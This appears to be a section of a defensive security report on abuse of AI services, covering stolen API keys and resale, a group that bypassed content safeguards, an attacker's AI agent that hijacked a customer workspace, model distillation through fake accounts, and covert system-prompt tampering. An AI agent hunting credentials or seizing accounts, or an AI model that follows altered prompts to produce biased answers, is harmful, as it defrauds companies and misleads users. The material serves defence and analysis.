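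Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases of LLMjacking to mid-2024. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026, describes a more organised trade. It draws on several incidents that Google's Mandiant unit investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

Thieves find some API keys in code that programmers have published on GitHub. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one group that tested the keys it found with requests too small to trigger an alert. More often, thieves steal a credential for a company's cloud account and use it to reach the models in that account. If the company has no AI service, they may activate one. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never activated the services they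 were billed for.

The thieves often leave sales to other criminals. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. Some of their customers may want lower prices or live where the models are unavailable. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says high prices and regional restrictions have created a large grey market for access to models.

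One mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. If those calls account for the whole bill, each cost a little under $2. At $10 per million tokens, $2 pays for 200,000 tokens, so many subscribers were probably running long agent or coding tasks. Jet Night would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to pay such a bill itself, so Google has good reason to think the business depends on stolen keys.

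Charges at some other victims exceeded $100,000 in a day. These figures show how fast charges can grow, but they come from companies that called in Mandiant, and those companies probably lost more than most victims. The typical loss from a stolen key is therefore probably smaller.

Even a short-lived key can allow large charges. If the calls in the Jet Night case were evenly spread, a key that expired after one hour would still have allowed charges of roughly $120,000. A daily spending limit of $5,000 would have kept the loss near that amount if the cloud company had enforced it immediately, but an email alert the next morning would have come too late.

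The limit also has to cover the whole account. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted service accounts while watching the victim's bill, so a separate limit on each account would have done little to stop this. But a thief who reaches an account-wide limit also cuts off the victim's own applications. Restricting each key to the models its application needs helps prevent that, since a key that works only with a small, cheap model is worth little to a mixer.

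Google also recommends multifactor authentication. This helps protect an account if its password is stolen, but not if a thief steals a token from someone who has already logged in. One group got such tokens by tricking people into pasting them into a fake sign-up page.

### Stolen keys and forbidden images

Stolen credentials can be used to produce harmful content as well as to run up a large bill. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group called Storm-2139, whose customers wanted material that Microsoft's AI services were supposed to refuse. Microsoft says the group collected publicly exposed customer credentials, used them to access accounts for AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access. The group also gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their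 consent.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over what CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, describes as an alleged hacking service based on stolen Microsoft API keys. Microsoft obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The details of the operation are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case, and the seizure order was a preliminary measure, not a verdict.

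A spending limit would have helped little here, because a few images cost almost nothing to generate and the harm falls on the people depicted. Short-lived keys suit this case better, because a key that expires within an hour is useless to anyone who finds it on a public page the next day. Companies can also scan public code for their own keys, though criminals who scan the same code may find them first.

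### An attack that failed, and two that didn't

Companies rarely report failed attacks, but the AI search company Perplexity reported one in December 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that an attacker's AI agent spent two weeks looking for credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers several companies' models through one API.

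The agent tried to make Perplexity's servers request cloud credentials on its behalf. It also guessed the names of files that might contain secrets, and Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours. Perplexity says its software checked the destination of outgoing requests and the permissions of each caller, and that these controls blocked every probe.

Limits on each account or address would have been less effective, because the attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. At its peak, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends but later returned to 19 of them for new ideas. A human intruder would probably have given up on more of them, so defenders can't assume that an attacker will get bored and stop.

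In its account, which is flattering to the company, Perplexity says its own agent product raised the alarm. But the attacker had left more than 10,000 files exposed on a server, and Perplexity used them to identify and warn two other victims. At one of these companies, the attacking agent found a customer's access token in the code's version history. Somebody had deleted the token from the current version, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take control of the customer's workspace.

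Deleting a key from a file doesn't revoke it, so an attacker still had a working credential, as happened when Cline failed to delete the right key. If the customer's token had expired automatically, nobody would have had to remember to revoke it. A token with narrower rights would also have kept the agent from having full control of the workspace.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

A company that wants to train its own model on the replies of a competitor's model can open accounts instead of stealing keys. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

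According to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax's campaign accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek's for over 150,000. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was responsible for only about 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges could still have been useful for training, since they are 15 times the largest set of replies in the extraction benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues.

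Other developers made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' replies, according to the online journal Just Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts to copy Gemini. The technology news site TechInformed reports that one group of more than 100,000 prompts was meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

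When TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations in February, none of the three laboratories had publicly answered them or responded to journalists' questions. Their silence doesn't show that the accusations are true. Anthropic, which competes with all three, holds the records that could link the accounts to the laboratories, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution. The case against DeepSeek is somewhat stronger because two developers accused it separately.

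There is also disagreement about how wrong the practice is. Fortune (2026) questions where the line is between theft and standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself calls training one model on another's outputs a widely used and legitimate method. Developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic objects that the laboratories used false accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune presents this as an alleged breach of "corporate law", but the passage it quotes from Anthropic mentions only the terms and restrictions.

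These campaigns are hard to stop with limits on individual accounts. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Spending limits don't help either if the copier is willing to pay. A provider would have to verify customers' identities when they open accounts, since 24,000 convincing identities are much harder to collect than email addresses. It would also have to look for signs that many accounts are connected, such as shared payment details. Stricter checks would shut out some honest customers, and they would work less well against resellers, who can pass on requests from buyers the provider never sees.

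### Changes and tools inside the company

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that early on 14 May someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review and broken its internal policies.

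The statement didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review, so outsiders can't tell whether that person got past a technical barrier or skipped a step that the software never enforced. But the case shows that changing one prompt can alter a widely used product within hours, without an outside attacker or any change to the model.

xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock. The first measure is the one that would have stopped this change, as long as software enforces it by refusing to load a prompt that a second person hasn't approved. A log of every change would help the company find out who made it and restore the old version. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for strange instructions, but they have to trust that the published version is the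 one in use.

The Binance thieves were outsiders who had acquired an insider's access, and they used an internal AI tool to reach two developers' systems. Such a tool is more dangerous if it has broad rights of its own, because a thief on an employee's computer can then use it to reach systems that the employee couldn't. If the tool has only the employee's rights, the thief can work faster but gains no new access.

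The most relevant control is therefore to give the tool a short-lived key with the current user's rights, and to require another person's approval before it accesses a colleague's system. This might not have prevented the theft, because the thieves had infected more than one engineer's computer and could have tried another route. A spending limit on the AI tool would not have helped, since the thieves wanted cryptocurrency rather than free use of the model.

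### Ordinary flaws with unusual consequences

Security specialists disagree about whether cases like Lilli's pose a new kind of risk. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that the method of entry was ordinary and that "the model became the interface to a compromised application." D'Angelo co-founded a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, so this isn't the view one would expect from commercial interest alone. Kiledjian agrees that the security failure was conventional but accepts that it could have had consequences specific to AI.

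The other cases support this view of how attackers get in. BodySnatcher depended on a shared secret, and LLMjacking relies on stolen credentials, much as some cryptocurrency mining has. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably check its endpoints and keys before buying a detector for hostile prompts.

Writable prompts fit that account less well. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that Lilli's flaws were classic ones, but that traditional security frameworks have no category for the risk of someone silently changing how an assistant reasons. Wharton's article goes further, comparing such a change to a supply-chain attack on a company's decisions. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the problem as an old bug with new consequences.

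Rai overstates the novelty. Security teams have long had to protect settings and records from unauthorised changes, and a stored prompt is another such record. The difference is that the effect of a changed prompt can be hard to see. If an intruder changes a supplier's bank account number, an accountant can find the error by comparing it with an invoice. A changed prompt affects thousands of differently worded answers, each of which may look reasonable.

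Suppose an intruder edits an assistant's prompt so that it recommends one of two equally good suppliers 55% of the time instead of 50%. The company would need about 1,600 recommendations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a standard statistical test. Grok's altered prompt came to light quickly because it produced bizarre answers, which a careful intruder would avoid.

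Comparing prompts is much easier than comparing answers. Before each use, the server can calculate a short fingerprint of the prompt and check it against the fingerprint of the approved version. If even one character has changed, the fingerprints won't match and the server can refuse to run. The approved fingerprint must be stored where an intruder with access to the prompt database can't change it, or they could replace both the prompt and its fingerprint.

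CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no log trail, but Kiledjian points out that this depends on what the database records. A few visitors to the Danish decoys have already shown some interest in making such changes.

A log of prompt changes also helps after a break-in. Wharton's article advises companies to ask whether an intruder altered a model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its past answers. If the log shows that a prompt was different for six hours, the company can review the answers from those hours. Without a log, it might have to review every answer since the flaw first appeared, which in Lilli's case could cover more than two years of consultants' work.
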